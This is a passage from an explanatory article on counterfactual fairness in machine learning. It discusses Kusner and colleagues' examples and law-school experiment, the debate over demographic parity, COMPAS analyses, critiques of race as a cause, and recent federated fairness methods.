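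Another possible error is to overlook a factor that affects two of the variables in the graph. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) provides tools for calculating the most unfairness such a factor could cause. Even when the factor was strong, counterfactually fair predictors lost less fairness than ordinary ones, including those that omitted the protected attribute. An imperfect causal model can therefore be better than none, though the paper tests only this kind of error.

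### Whether counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

In the first row of the table, the corrected cutoff admits 60 people from each group, exactly as demographic parity would. According to the summary in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) shows that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that developers can modify any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. A later paper is titled *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

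The second row shows why the equivalence needs a further assumption. With the correct 5-point adjustment, the college admits 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B. This is counterfactually fair, because being in group B did not cause the difference in skill, but it violates demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues derive demographic parity only for cases where the data determine the hidden qualities exactly and those qualities are independent of group. A college that makes this assumption could get the same result without a causal model by admitting the top 60 from each group.

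### Why correcting the features does not clean the labels

Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. With U for aggression, G for race, X for the preference for red cars and Y for accidents, suppose that

X = αG + βU and Y = γU.

If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it overcharges people of the race more likely to drive the colour associated with accidents. If it also uses race, ordinary regression subtracts the effect of race on colour, and the prediction becomes γU, which depends only on aggression (U). In this example, including the protected attribute removes the unfairness caused by leaving it out.

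The regression corrects the features here only because the labels are sound. In another of their examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records. Race affects where people live because of segregated housing, and police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most. The label now depends on neighbourhood as well, so Y = γU + θX. The same regression reproduces this label, including the amount αθG that comes from race.

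Kusner and colleagues propose predicting the label from U alone, which they say removes historical biases "as a by-product". This removes the difference between groups, but the wrong labels still influence the result. Suppose the college recovers everyone's skill correctly but trains its classifier on its own past decisions, made with the uncorrected cutoff. Those decisions admitted all the qualified As but only the Bs with a skill of 70. At skill levels of 60 and 65, exactly half the past applicants got in. A classifier that admits people only at skill levels where more than half of past applicants got in would admit only those with a skill of 70.

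This classifier admits 20 people from each group and is counterfactually fair, but it rejects 40 qualified As and 40 qualified Bs. The errors in the Bs' labels now harm both groups equally. With slightly more As in the records, the rate would have risen above one half and the classifier would have admitted everyone qualified. That outcome would also have been counterfactually fair, because counterfactual fairness does not depend on whether decisions are correct.

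### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex had biased all three measures, so no observed feature was safe to use directly.

The first fair model, Fair K, assumes that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, that affects their college grades, LSAT score and first-year grades. It estimates this knowledge and predicts first-year grades from that estimate alone. The second, Fair Add, predicts each student's college grades and LSAT score from race and sex, and keeps only the differences between the actual and predicted values.

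| Model | What it uses | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What race and sex do not explain in college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. These errors are measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so they do not show that the fair models are worse at predicting ability.

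Kusner and colleagues also simulated how the other two models' predictions would change if students' race or sex were different. Changing race altered the full model's predictions noticeably and the unaware model's somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the estimated effect of sex on grades and LSAT scores was very small. The simulation assumed that the model behind Fair K was true. They defend this as the usual way to test causal methods, but the experiment therefore cannot show that the assumptions fit real law students.

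On the entrance test, Fair Add would compare each applicant's score with their own group's average. This would remove the whole 10-point gap in scores, even if part of it is a real difference in skill.

### Ranges instead of single answers

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) accept that data often cannot determine a counterfactual. They use an algorithm and background knowledge to find a plausible causal graph, then sample many models that fit both the graph and the data to get a range of answers.

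They applied this to the COMPAS tool's risk scores. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being a man would have raised the chance of a high risk score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For a similar woman charged with a felony, the change was between −6 and 31 points, so even its direction was uncertain.

The result for race depends more on the graph than on the numbers. African American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. But the graph contained no chain of arrows from race to the score, only hidden common causes such as where people live, so COMPAS was counterfactually fair with respect to race by construction. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should still count as unfair, and they measure it separately as a "spurious" effect. They also illustrate their approach with a graph in which race affects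 criminal records, because judges may be stricter with some defendants. With that arrow in the graph, COMPAS would no longer be counterfactually fair by construction.

Better algorithms may reduce some of these errors. *CAFE* (2026), a method for predicting individual counterfactuals, had the lowest error on six of seven synthetic datasets when compared with seven other methods. The researchers chose datasets for which the correct graph could be learned from unlimited data. They caution that with limited data, mistakes about arrows or equations can still distort the predictions.

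### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some critics reject the question of what would have happened if a person's race had been different. As Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, these critics argue that a causal model must be able to change one variable without changing its surroundings. But if race is a social construct, it consists partly of norms about names, schools, neighbourhoods and so on. Changing an applicant from Black to white while keeping the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, also changes what the name and the degree mean to an employer.

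Most replies replace race with something easier to change. In one experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Some philosophers and statisticians say such studies measure the effect of perceived race, or of signals of race. Kusner and colleagues take a similar view. They treat a change of race as shorthand for numerous more specific changes, and they think denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive.

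Mossé and colleagues keep race as a cause but treat it as a higher-level description of its components, as red is of crimson and scarlet. If a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, the object's being red and its being crimson both explain why. Likewise, changing race means changing some of the features that make it up, so it is not a problem that race and those features change together. Someone still has to decide which features are part of race and which are separate qualifications, and different decisions can lead to different conclusions about discrimination.

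The objection is weaker for some uses of causal models than for others. To correct the entrance test, the college only has to know that the test scores Bs 10 points too low, which it could learn by comparing scores with a better measure of skill. But a court that asks what a defendant's criminal record would have been if they were white has to imagine the defendant's whole life in another group. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis partly because it is unclear how to interpret such counterfactuals.

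### Fair policies that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan and colleagues assumed the causal model was right and examined what happens when a college applies the measures correctly. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with limited places, where one racial group had fewer educational opportunities. For each causal definition of fairness they tested, they found another policy that would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse student body than the policy satisfying the definition. They then proved that, under mild conditions, such a better policy exists for almost every possible population.

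Everyone who wants more graduates and has a neutral or positive view of diversity would therefore prefer a different policy. This group includes many decision-makers but not every applicant, since some people admitted under the fair policy would lose their places. It also excludes anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake and would accept fewer graduates to get it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not unique to causal measures.

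In a simulation of college admissions, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. Suppose the highest chance of admission is 0.9, and an applicant in group A has it. In group B, this applicant might have had any of several scores, and both measures require their average chance over those scores to be 0.9. Since no one's chance exceeds 0.9, each of those scores must carry a chance of exactly 0.9. If every score is possible, everyone in group B has a chance of 0.9. Everyone else in group A must then have the same chance, because it has to equal the average for their counterfactual selves in group B.

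The argument fails if changing someone's group shifts their score by a fixed amount. A B who scored 50 then has only one counterfactual score, 60, and the college can use cutoffs of 60 for As and 50 for Bs. The entrance test example and Fair Add both have this form. With 120 places, the college fills every place with a qualified applicant, so no other policy could admit more qualified applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts. They recommend using causal models to predict each policy's consequences and choosing the policy with the best results.

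### Selective counterfactual consistency

Some recent methods try to avoid using a full causal graph. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, matches people with their nearest neighbours in merit because accurate graphs are hard to build. This matching brings back the problem of deciding what counts as merit.

*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations, such as a bank and an employer, that hold different facts about the same people and train a model together without sharing raw data. Its method, selective counterfactual consistency, sorts features into three kinds: those the protected attribute does not affect, those it affects in ways a policy permits, and proxies that should not influence the decision. The method then gives each person the permitted features they might have had in another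 group, and penalises the model if its prediction changes.

In one test on German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, 0.12% of decisions changed, compared with 6.24% for the best of four other methods. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.4%.

The sorting relies on a statistical screen that flags features that are easier to predict when a blurred version of the protected attribute is available. For every dataset in the experiments, the 60% of features with the strongest signal counted as affected by the protected attribute, and half of those as proxies. Wasif and colleagues say that the screen only provides candidates, and that people should set and review the policy.

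The policy matters because the counterfactual versions leave the first kind of feature and the proxies unchanged. In the hiring example, the classifier that rejects every B relies on neighbourhood. If neighbourhood falls into either category, none of its decisions would change, just as in a flip test. The method defends against proxies separately, by training the model to hide the protected attribute. In the credit data, an attacker could still infer the attribute with 57.9% accuracy, compared with about 62% for the other methods and 50% for guessing. Wasif and colleagues warn that a system can be "consistently discriminatory" if the policy behind it is biased.
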